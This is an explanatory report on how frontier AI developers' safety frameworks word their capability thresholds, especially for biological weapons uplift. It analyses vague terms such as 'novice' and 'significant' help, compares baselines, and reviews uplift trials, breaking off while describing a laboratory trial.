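# Undefined and qualitative terms in the capability thresholds of AI safety frameworks

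## What is a capability threshold, and which of its words decide whether it is met?

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The thresholds cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating the development of AI itself. Many thresholds depend on ordinary words like "significantly" or "meaningful", and the company that wrote the threshold usually also decides whether a model meets it.

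*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, compares four types of threshold a developer could use. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model may be harmful and a large one benign. A risk threshold caps the estimated probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of failures to estimate from. With an outcome threshold, a developer identifies an intolerable event and a scenario leading to it, then tests whether the model would uniquely enable that scenario. A capability threshold describes what the model can do, which is more closely tied to harm than the amount of computation and easier to measure than a probability.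 The Forum found this type the most common but did not settle how to determine that a model has crossed such a threshold.

### Where the commitments came from

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September of that year. The first version sorted safeguards into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter containment rules for laboratories handling more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, highlighted the company's commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its models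 reached a level whose safety procedures it could not yet follow. The commitment had the form "if a model can do X, then we do Y", with a pause as the fallback when Y was not ready.

OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and METR counts four more that joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds.

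These voluntary frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires the risk tiers that a signatory defines to be "measurable".

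Anthropic has since loosened the "then" half of the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that language in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, lists for each threshold what Anthropic itself plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic must still state in its periodic Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds. If a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer.

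### Why the "if" needs words that an assessor can apply

Writing thresholds in advance gives companies time to build safeguards against biological or cyber misuse. The Frontier Model Forum says that decisions about safety measures become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. Both benefits depend on two people who look at the same test results tending to agree on whether a threshold has been met. Otherwise, the company makes its real decision when the results come in, with a finished product waiting to be released.

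Companies have been fairly open about leaving room for judgement. Microsoft, as METR quotes it, prefers qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore differ greatly from another's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that its thresholds "concretely describe" what an AI system might do or help someone do, but the decision that a model has reached one still rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

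How a threshold's wording is read determines which safeguards apply. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that in August 2026 the company tightened security and paused some internal work because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. How the wording is read also determines whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise, because they cannot check this without knowing whether the threshold was met.

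Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. When a term is undefined, such an incentive can affect the assessment without anyone being dishonest. An assessor who would rather not find "significant" help can require a little more help before calling it significant, without breaking any rule.

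### The five parts of a threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a good example because OpenAI specified some parts of it carefully and others hardly at all. The wording dates from April 2025 and may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Currently, a model is High if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Before applying the threshold, an assessor has to specify the actor, the amount of help, the baseline, the resulting harm and the conditions of use.

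The actor is a "novice", which OpenAI explains as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That presumably includes a recent biology graduate but not someone who has never studied science. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a public explanation of the same risk, refers instead to "people with minimal expertise", which sounds like less training. A model that could help the graduate but nobody less trained would fit the framework's description but perhaps not the public explanation's.

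OpenAI measures the amount of help only by the word "meaningful", which it does not define. The word "counterfactual" narrows the threshold to help the person would otherwise have lacked, which specialists call uplift. The threshold also doesn't specify how many novices must benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted after the new text appeared, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would be either a hundred successful weapon-makers or a million.

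The baseline is the most clearly specified part. OpenAI set it at 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, so the comparison is roughly with textbooks, journals and search engines. Fixing the year also keeps the baseline from rising each time people adopt a new generation of models for looking things up.

OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the person be able to "create" a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent describes people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, which involves more steps at which they could fail. A footnote in OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the footnote defines what the framework as a whole is meant to prevent. The High row contains no figure for how destructive a "threat" has to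 be, so an assessor must decide how far the footnote applies.

The High row does not specify whether the model only answers questions or can also order materials and operate equipment, or how much of the work a human does. OpenAI was more explicit about Critical, the next level up. One way to reach it in biology is for a model, once "connected to tools and equipment", to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". For High, a reader has to infer these conditions from the chapter on testing. There OpenAI commits to evaluating models at their highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the files that would let anyone run and modify it, testers should also try further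 training. These instructions cover how to draw out a model's full ability, but they do not define the ability required for High.

Small changes in the wording of such conditions can change whether a model meets them. The Critical threshold for cyber also contains the phrase "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level, paraphrased the condition as working "without a person guiding each step". Taken literally, the paraphrase would include a model that occasionally needs a person's help, which the original would exclude. OpenAI probably intended only a plain-language summary, but an assessor with a borderline model would have to choose between the two wordings.

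### Vague words and ambiguous words

Terms can leave an assessor unable to tell whether a threshold is met in two ways, which need different fixes. A vague term has no sharp boundary. A model that cuts the time a novice needs to make a weapon from ten years to a month significantly helps, while one that saves an afternoon does not. Informed people will disagree about some cases in between, and can still disagree once they have all the facts. If an experiment showed that novices with a model complete 30% more of the laboratory steps than novices without it, it would measure the uplift but would not settle whether 30% is "significant".

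An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be quite precise. The clearest case is "double the rate of progress" in Anthropic's AI research threshold, which the company has reworded more than once. The phrase could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup, is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81.

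Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that. Even if it produced two years of algorithmic gains in one, with computing power growing as before, the scaleup would be 3 × 9 = 27. An assessor using the productivity reading could therefore declare the threshold met when progress was still far too slow to meet it on Anthropic's reading.

One sentence resolved that ambiguity. Vagueness is harder to fix, because someone has to choose a cutoff that the word does not supply, and any cutoff will look a bit arbitrary. Some phrases are both ambiguous and vague. In OpenAI's biology threshold, help to "novice" actors could mean help that works for a few of them or for most, and "meaningful" is vague on either reading.

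### Ways of settling a term

A framework can give an assessor more guidance in several ways, each adding what can be called operational detail. The table orders them from most to least reliant on judgement.

| Way of settling the term | Wording from a framework | What the assessor must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | "significantly help" (Anthropic); "meaningful" assistance (OpenAI) | Where the line falls |
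| By example | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)"; harm comparable to that of COVID-19 (Anthropic) | How closely a case must resemble the example |
| By reference date or population | Tools available in 2021 (OpenAI); the best AI models as of 2023 (Anthropic) | What people could have done with those tools |
| By number | A new model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI); AI that replaces research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5" (Anthropic) | How to measure the quantity |
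| By named test | Benchmark scores, which METR finds central to the policies of xAI and Magic | Whether the test tracks the danger |

A term further down the table is easier to apply but does not necessarily describe the danger better. Even a number leaves a threshold vague if it is unclear what should be counted. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic refers to "a small number" of world-leading specialists and explains in a footnote that this means, for example, hundreds, but the footnote does not clarify which specialists are "world-leading".

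Named tests have the opposite weakness, because they can give a clear result while measuring slightly the wrong thing. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in October 2024, reasoning that they may miss emerging risks or trigger well before the real point of concern. OpenAI combines fixed tests with judgment. It sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed beforehand on automated tests, but a model that exceeds one has only *possibly* reached the capability threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper study before it decides.

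Most thresholds mix these methods. OpenAI's High threshold for biology defines the baseline by a date and the actor by a loosely described population, but it doesn't define how much help is enough. Even with a precise baseline, an assessor can know exactly which tools the novice had in 2021, carefully measure how much more that person can do with the model, and still have no rule for deciding whether the improvement meets the threshold.

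## Who counts as a novice or a low-resourced actor?

A threshold for biological or chemical weapons has to describe the person a model would help. The description matters because the world has far more science graduates than trained microbiologists, so a model that helps graduates build these weapons creates many more potential attackers than one that helps only specialists. Among four leading developers, one briefly defines this person, one gives an example, and two do neither.

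### How the companies describe the person

OpenAI comes closest to a definition. Its High threshold concerns "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It gives no example, so an assessor has to decide which subjects are relevant and how much study still counts as basic. The same row describes the danger as more frequent attacks by "non-state actors", which excludes government weapons programmes but little else. Critical, the level above, refers only to "an expert". A doctoral student two years into a virology project might count as a novice or an expert under these descriptions.

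Anthropic gives an example instead, describing people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the example includes a mathematician or a civil engineer who has never worked in a laboratory. In a post on biological risk, Anthropic said it had strengthened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out uplift to "people with basic STEM backgrounds", a phrase that might include people without a degree.

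Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the phrase "low to medium resourced actors" in its main weapons threshold and in a lower threshold for significant but less than severe harm, but it neither defines the phrase nor gives an example. Its three-page glossary instead covers terms from Google's own process, such as "safety cases", "alert thresholds" and "high-risk internal deployments". The main threshold also refers to uplift in "reference scenarios". Google has developed specific scenarios for each type of risk, and these presumably specify who the attacker is, but the framework does not describe them.

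The only clue is in a passage about protecting the model from theft, where Google considers low to medium resourced actors unlikely to pose a substantial threat at the level of "OC3 groups", a category that RAND, a research organisation, uses to rank attackers who might steal a model. This puts a rough upper limit on the actors' hacking skill. It is little guide to their laboratory equipment, since a group could be bad at hacking and still be well equipped.

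"Resourced" is also ambiguous. It could refer only to money and equipment, or also to skill. On the narrower reading, a virologist with no budget is a low-resourced actor, and a model that helped only virologists could meet the threshold. If skill counts as a resource, the same virologist might not qualify.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, sorts people mainly by skill. Its scenarios for known weapons of medium impact involve "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill, while those for high-impact weapons involve a "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors". An appendix defines "substantially contribute" and "uniquely enabling" but doesn't define any of these descriptions of people.

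Meta lists abilities that a model might need to help the less skilled cells, including graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to summarise science for "a non-expert audience". This suggests that the people in those cells lack graduate-level knowledge themselves. Meta is withholding the full details of its scenarios while it decides how to balance transparency and security, so its assessors may have a fuller description than the public does. A highly skilled scientist working alone with little money fits none of the groups as the published wording describes them.

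Other companies divide people up differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the wording that six companies used in May 2025. Microsoft gave "STEM education" as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor, above a separate "low-skilled" category, whereas OpenAI counted roughly the same graduate as a novice. Amazon's term, "non-subject matter expert", would include a professor of physics. The Forum considered these slight variations on one threshold about people with "limited scientific expertise". That seems fair for a typical case, such as a recent graduate with no specialist training, but less so for the physics professor.

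The problem is mostly confined to weapons. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google do not describe the attacker at all.

### What the descriptions leave out

Someone's chance of carrying out a difficult laboratory project depends on more than education. The table shows which other details the four companies include when they describe the less expert attacker.

| Detail | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
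|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of study | "Relevant" | Any STEM subject, going by the example | Not stated | Not stated |
| Laboratory experience | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Money | Not stated | Not stated | "Low to medium" resources, with no figure | Assessors "may" consider costs |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Team size | Not stated | "Individuals or groups" | Not stated | "Small cells", with no number |
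| Access to materials | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly part of "resources" | Assessors "may" consider it |

Laboratory experience is probably the most contested omission. One biology graduate may have spent three summers working in a laboratory, while another with the same degree may have written a dissertation using only a computer. Specialists disagree about how much this difference matters. The traditional view is that laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, a chatbot would struggle to teach them.

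Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and argue that language models can put into words much of what a technical project needs to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and notes that information alone may not give someone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a definition of "novice" can omit laboratory experience without losing much. Otherwise, two assessors could picture quite different novices and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

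Time and money are easier to specify. According to the Forum's summary of the wording in force in May 2025, Anthropic assumed that attackers had funding and up to one year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current threshold does not specify time or funding. An attacker with a year can practise a technique, fail several times and start again, which may not be possible in a month. An assessor who assumes a month-long project will therefore tend to judge the same model less dangerous than an assessor who assumes a year.

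One of OpenAI's tests for choosing which risks to track is whether the harm would already be possible with existing tools "by that threat actor, or for that cost", but OpenAI doesn't attach a cost to the High threshold. Meta allows its assessors to consider money, restricted materials and access to laboratories, but doesn't require them to.

### Three invented people

OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's example both cover a biology graduate who took the usual laboratory courses, earns an ordinary salary, has no access to a laboratory and works alone. Google's wording probably does too, because the graduate has few resources, whatever their training. Meta's wording fits the graduate's skill, but one person is not obviously a "small cell". That is unlikely to matter in practice, since a model that could guide the graduate alone could presumably also guide the graduate in a small group.

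Anthropic's example covers a software engineer who has a computer science degree but last studied biology at school, since computer science is a STEM subject. Whether OpenAI's definition covers the engineer depends on how an assessor reads the word "relevant". A strict assessor would say that programming does not prepare anyone to work with microbes, while a more generous one might say that the engineer's skills are useful because much of modern biology relies on software. Google's wording does not distinguish the engineer from the biology graduate if their resources are similar, and Meta would probably call the engineer low-skilled.

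A group with mixed training is hard to classify. For example, four people might have $300,000, a rented workshop and a year to work, but only one has a master's degree in microbiology and the other three have no scientific training. Under OpenAI's definition, the three may have too little background to be novices, and the microbiologist may have too much. The threshold doesn't specify whether to judge a group by its best-trained member or by all of its members together.

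Anthropic explicitly includes groups and mentions "relatively small teams" in its recommendation for the industry at this threshold, so four people are not too many. But the microbiologist has more training than the example describes. Under Google's wording, the answer depends on whether $300,000 is a medium or a large amount, and Google gives no figure. The group best fits Meta's "small cells", if a master's degree counts as moderate skill.

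Some of these doubts matter more than others. Suppose an assessor finds that a model can enable software engineers to make a known biological threat. OpenAI's definition may not cover engineers, but biology graduates know more and could almost certainly do the same with the model's help, so the threshold would be met either way. But if the model can help only the microbiologist, the result depends on whether a master's degree still counts as a "basic" background.

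The upper limit of each description therefore matters much more than the lower one, and none of the four companies specifies it. Anthropic gives a person with an undergraduate degree as an example of someone inside the category, which does not tell an assessor how much more training would put a person outside it.

This reasoning has an exception, because thresholds measure uplift rather than final ability. If a model taught only what biology graduates already know, engineers would gain a lot and the graduates almost nothing. This could easily happen with a routine laboratory task, but it is less likely with a whole weapon, which neither group could normally make unaided.

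### The expert team in Anthropic's other weapons threshold

Anthropic describes the actor in much more detail in its threshold for novel weapons. The actor is a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top-tier international programmes. Anthropic says it chose this kind of team because it is realistic for real attackers. A model meets the threshold if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number (hundreds, for example) of world-leading specialists.

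This description settles cases that the threshold for known weapons would leave open. The invented group of four, with $300,000 and one master's degree, falls well short of the example, while a group with $5 million and three recent PhDs from leading universities would fit it. It is still unclear whether the PhDs must be in biology and whether "support" means employment or occasional advice, but an assessor can compare a group's budget and training with the example. The wording also no longer depends on a government being involved, unlike a version from March 2025, which described the users as "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026).

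Naming the specialist whom the model would replace also helps, because an assessor can identify what that specialist would do for the team and then test whether the model can do it. The threshold for known weapons offers no such comparison, because it depends on whether the model "significantly" helps a person with little training.

Anthropic could write a similar footnote for the less expert attacker. It might describe one to five people who have $50,000, a year to work and no graduate training in the life sciences. Perhaps Anthropic has not done so because the exact boundary now matters less to the company. It already plans to maintain or improve the safeguards attached to the known-weapons threshold, so deciding whether a new model just reaches that threshold would change little. The boundary matters more for a developer that has not yet built those safeguards.

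### Whom an uplift trial would need to recruit

An uplift trial compares how well people perform with and without a model. The Frontier Model Forum considers such trials well suited to showing whether a model can help non-experts troubleshoot laboratory protocols. To run one, researchers must turn a word like "novice" into recruitment criteria, and the frameworks offer little guidance. Meta defines an uplift study as a test of how much a model improves "a person or group's ability" compared with a control group, but does not specify what kind of person. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds do not include recruitment criteria either.

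A trial can therefore reasonably describe its participants as novices even if they differ from the novices in a framework. Final-year biology students would come close to OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's example. Computer science graduates would clearly match only Anthropic's example. Participants with no scientific education would fall below both OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's example, although Meta would presumably count them as low-skilled.

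Researchers can draw different conclusions from a trial depending on whether its participants have less or more training than the people the threshold describes. Suppose the threshold describes biology graduates. If people with no scientific education can do a task only with a model's help, biology graduates probably could do it with that help too, so the result is strong evidence that the model reaches the threshold. If they fail, biology graduates might still have succeeded. In a trial of doctoral students, failure is reassuring about less trained people, but success may only show that the model helps those who were already close to being experts.

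Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose 50 biology graduates and 50 software engineers attempt a task with a model's help, and nobody in the control group completes it. If 15 of the graduates and one of the engineers succeed, the overall success rate is 16%, but the rate is 30% for the graduates, whom OpenAI's definition most clearly covers, and 2% for the engineers. An assessor who sees only the overall figure will underestimate how much the model helps the graduates by almost half.

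Researchers cannot study the low-resourced actors in Google's threshold simply by recruiting people with little money, because participants become fairly well resourced for the length of a trial if the organisers provide a laboratory, equipment and materials. The researchers would have to limit what they provide, or at least estimate what it would have cost participants to obtain it themselves. They would also have to choose a duration, and a two-week trial would give participants far less time than the year in Anthropic's earlier wording. Meta's threshold refers to "small cells", but people who work separately in a trial cannot divide up tasks or correct each other's mistakes as a team could.

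Researchers also cannot easily recruit for determination. A volunteer may give up after a few failed attempts, while someone like the bomb-maker in Brent and McKelvey's example keeps going. Participants' failure in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of safety, even when their education matches the framework exactly.

The Forum distinguishes between people with no scientific background, those with a general STEM background and those with an advanced biology degree. Reporting results separately for these groups, along with each participant's laboratory experience, would let an assessor identify the participants a threshold describes. It would also show how quickly a model's usefulness falls as training decreases, which results for a single group of "novices" cannot show.

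## How much help is significant, and compared with what?

To decide whether a model's help is "significant", an assessor needs to know how much help counts and what baseline to compare it with, meaning the tools and information the person would have without the model. A chatbot might make a novice four times as likely to succeed as a search engine would, but barely more likely than last year's chatbots would. In their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Google state a baseline, Anthropic states one only for novel weapons, and Meta doesn't specify one, while none of the four says how much help counts as significant.

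### The words for size

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Its current policy gives no number for the phrase, but the recommendation beside it uses the same adverb, asking developers to argue that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This hints at measuring help by a person's chance of success, but a model could also make a project cheaper or faster without making it more likely to work. Even without a number, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known weapons, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

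OpenAI's phrase is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" novices to create a known threat. "Enables" seems to require more than "help" does, since a person can get a lot of help and still fail. OpenAI's general description of High, capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", only replaces the undefined "meaningful" with "significantly", which is also vague. Its description of the danger behind the biology threshold, a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, is more useful. Frequency depends on everyone who might try, so an assessor who follows this wording would count attacks across a population and give less weight to how far one novice gets.

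Meta is the only one of the four to define the word it uses for the amount of help. It says that a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, while a "uniquely enabling" model is "an essential controlling factor". A substantial contribution is therefore less than an essential one, but "material" is about as vague as "substantial". Meta also writes of models that "meaningfully contribute" and of "a material increase in risk", and it is unclear whether it means the same amount by both. As a practical guide, its assessors compare test results, where possible, with the level of performance that Meta believes would remove an existing bottleneck, such as that of domain experts.

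Google's main weapons threshold does not specify how much "uplift" is needed, only that it must result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift", which presumably means enough to produce the same kind of additional harm. Google has therefore moved much of the vagueness from the amount of help to the expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so on this wording, a tiny increase in a novice's chance of success might be enough if a success would kill enough people.

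### The baselines

| Company | Baseline in the main weapons threshold | Other comparisons in the same framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | OpenAI's researchers in 2024, for AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | None stated for known weapons | The best AI models as of 2023, as an example, for novel weapons |
| Google | A world without generative AI | Other public models, for judging the risk that remains after safeguards |
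| Meta | None stated | A world without general-purpose AI, for choosing which risks to cover; existing AI models, for control groups in uplift studies |

Anthropic's example is in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, but the threshold for known weapons has no such footnote. The company used a baseline for known weapons when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, under an earlier version of its policy. It measured success against "tools available in 2023", according to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. An assessor might reasonably assume the same baseline today, but the current policy does not require it.

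The difference between 2021 and 2023 is large because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. If GPT-4 could already explain a difficult laboratory step, a new model that explains it equally well provides uplift over the tools of 2021 but not over the best models of 2023.

Google's baseline is the present world without generative AI rather than the world at a fixed date. An assessor has to imagine that world, which presumably still has today's laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised reagent kits among the changes that may have lowered the practical barriers to biological weapons. A novice in Google's imagined world might therefore do slightly better than one with the tools of 2021, so the same model's uplift would be slightly smaller against Google's baseline. This difference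 will probably grow as biotechnology improves.

Meta uses two different comparisons. It covers a risk only if nobody could currently bring about the outcome without general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as one whose control group has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". A dangerous model that is no more capable than its rivals could make a large difference compared with having no general-purpose AI, but none compared with having existing models. Meta doesn't specify which comparison assessors should use when they decide whether a model is "a material factor".

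### Differences and ratios

Even with a baseline, an assessor can express uplift in two ways. If p₀ is a person's chance of success with the baseline tools and p₁ is the chance with the model as well, then:

- Uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀
- Uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

In a hypothetical case, a novice who tries to make a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, 2 in 1,000 with the best models of 2023, and 4 in 1,000 with a new model.

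| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Chance with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 4 |
| Best models of 2023 | 2 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 |

Three assessors could accept all these figures and still disagree. Suppose two of them count a tripling as significant. The one who compares the model with having no AI would find that it significantly helps, while the one who compares it with the models of 2023 would find that it doesn't. The third might require a gain of one percentage point, or 10 in 1,000, and would find the help insignificant against either baseline.

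OpenAI's threshold would not resolve this either, because it doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable. Here the new model enables about three in every thousand novices who would have failed without AI.

Both measures can mislead. A rise from one in a billion to four in a billion is also a quadrupling, though it would hardly ever matter. A model that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.8, even though 40 more people in every hundred succeed.

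The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. In the invented case, the new model adds 0.03 expected successes compared with no AI if 10 people try, and 30 if 10,000 try, though the ratio is 4 both times. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar calculation that combines measured uplift with the number of potential attackers, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success in real conditions. The Forum also warns that there is no agreed method for this calculation, and the number of potential attackers is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate.

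A model may also change how many people try. If n₀ people would try without it and n₁ with it, and their chances of success are p₀ and p₁, the expected number of extra successes is n₁p₁ − n₀p₀. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.004, and 1,000 people would try without AI but 2,000 try once they know the new model can help. The expected increase is then 2,000 × 0.004 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 7, compared with 3 if the number of people had stayed at 1,000. An uplift trial cannot detect this effect, because its organisers decide how many people take part.

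For a weapon that could start a pandemic, the chance of at least one success may matter more than the average number of successes. If 100 people try independently, each with a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. In the invented case, that is about 10% without AI, 18% with the models of 2023 and 33% with the new model. Compared with no AI, the new model raises each person's chance by only 3 in 1,000, but it raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds by 23 percentage points.

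### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's baseline stays at 2021 however much the available tools improve. Google's is fixed more loosely, since it always excludes generative AI. Meta's definition of an uplift study uses a moving baseline, which includes whatever AI models people can already use.

Suppose everyone can now use the new model from the invented case, and a developer builds a successor that raises a novice's chance of success from 4 to 5 in 1,000. The successor's ratio is 5 compared with no AI, but only 1.25 compared with what people already have, which many assessors would consider insignificant. If ten models in a row each raised the chance by a quarter, novices would become more than nine times as likely to succeed, yet an assessor who compared each model with the one before it might never find that any of them significantly helped.

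A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can trigger safeguards on a model that adds no new danger. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, an attacker has little reason to get around the safeguards on this one. To deal with this problem, Google first compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. It then considers what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

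This separates the finding that a model is dangerous from the decision about how to respond. But a competitor with weak safeguards can make Google's own release look less risky. If several developers reasoned this way, each could cite the others to justify its own release.

Fixed baselines also become harder to test over time. A trial with a 2021 baseline would need volunteers who have not been influenced by chatbots, but most volunteers today have used them and may have learned some biology from them. A trial that used the best models of 2023 as its baseline would need models that their developers may have retired. In practice, researchers usually give the control group today's internet and block AI tools, which is close to Google's baseline but only a rough substitute for the others.

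### Anthropic's cut-offs for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic quantified significant help in one trial, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

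Anthropic had derived two cut-offs from its threat analysis. An uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create "significant additional risk", while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. A result between 2.8 and 5 times would show neither. The new model in the invented case would fall in this middle range compared with no AI, but its risk would be acceptable compared with the models of 2023.

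| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out significant help. That was sensible given how uncertain the scores were. If the control group's true average were at the bottom of its stated range and the Opus 4 group's at the top, the ratio would be above 6. With the opposite combination, it would be about 1.3. The groups were too small to show whether the model was above or below either cut-off.

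Another problem was that no model could have reached the upper cut-off's ratio of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. A ratio that works when unaided people rarely succeed can be impossible to reach when they score this high. The 0.8 required for "raw uplift" was also out of reach if the term means the difference between the two scores, since a perfect result would have been 0.75. If it means the assisted group's own score, a model could have reached 0.8, but the group assisted by Opus 4 scored 0.63.

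The choice of baseline also affected the result. Anthropic's stated baseline was the tools of 2023, which include chatbots, but its control group had only the internet. If chatbots from 2023 had raised that group's score from 25% to 35%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 1.8. Opus 4's score was 1.5 times that of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside it.

The score for a written plan also doesn't measure the probability of making a weapon. All the participants made critical errors, and a plan with twice as many marks may be no closer to working if one fatal mistake remains. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. It said it had used similar cut-offs anyway to be cautious, and was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

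Few other companies had run such a trial at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Both groups had a laboratory and the internet, including YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the researchers blocked AI tools for the other group. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together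 modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute.

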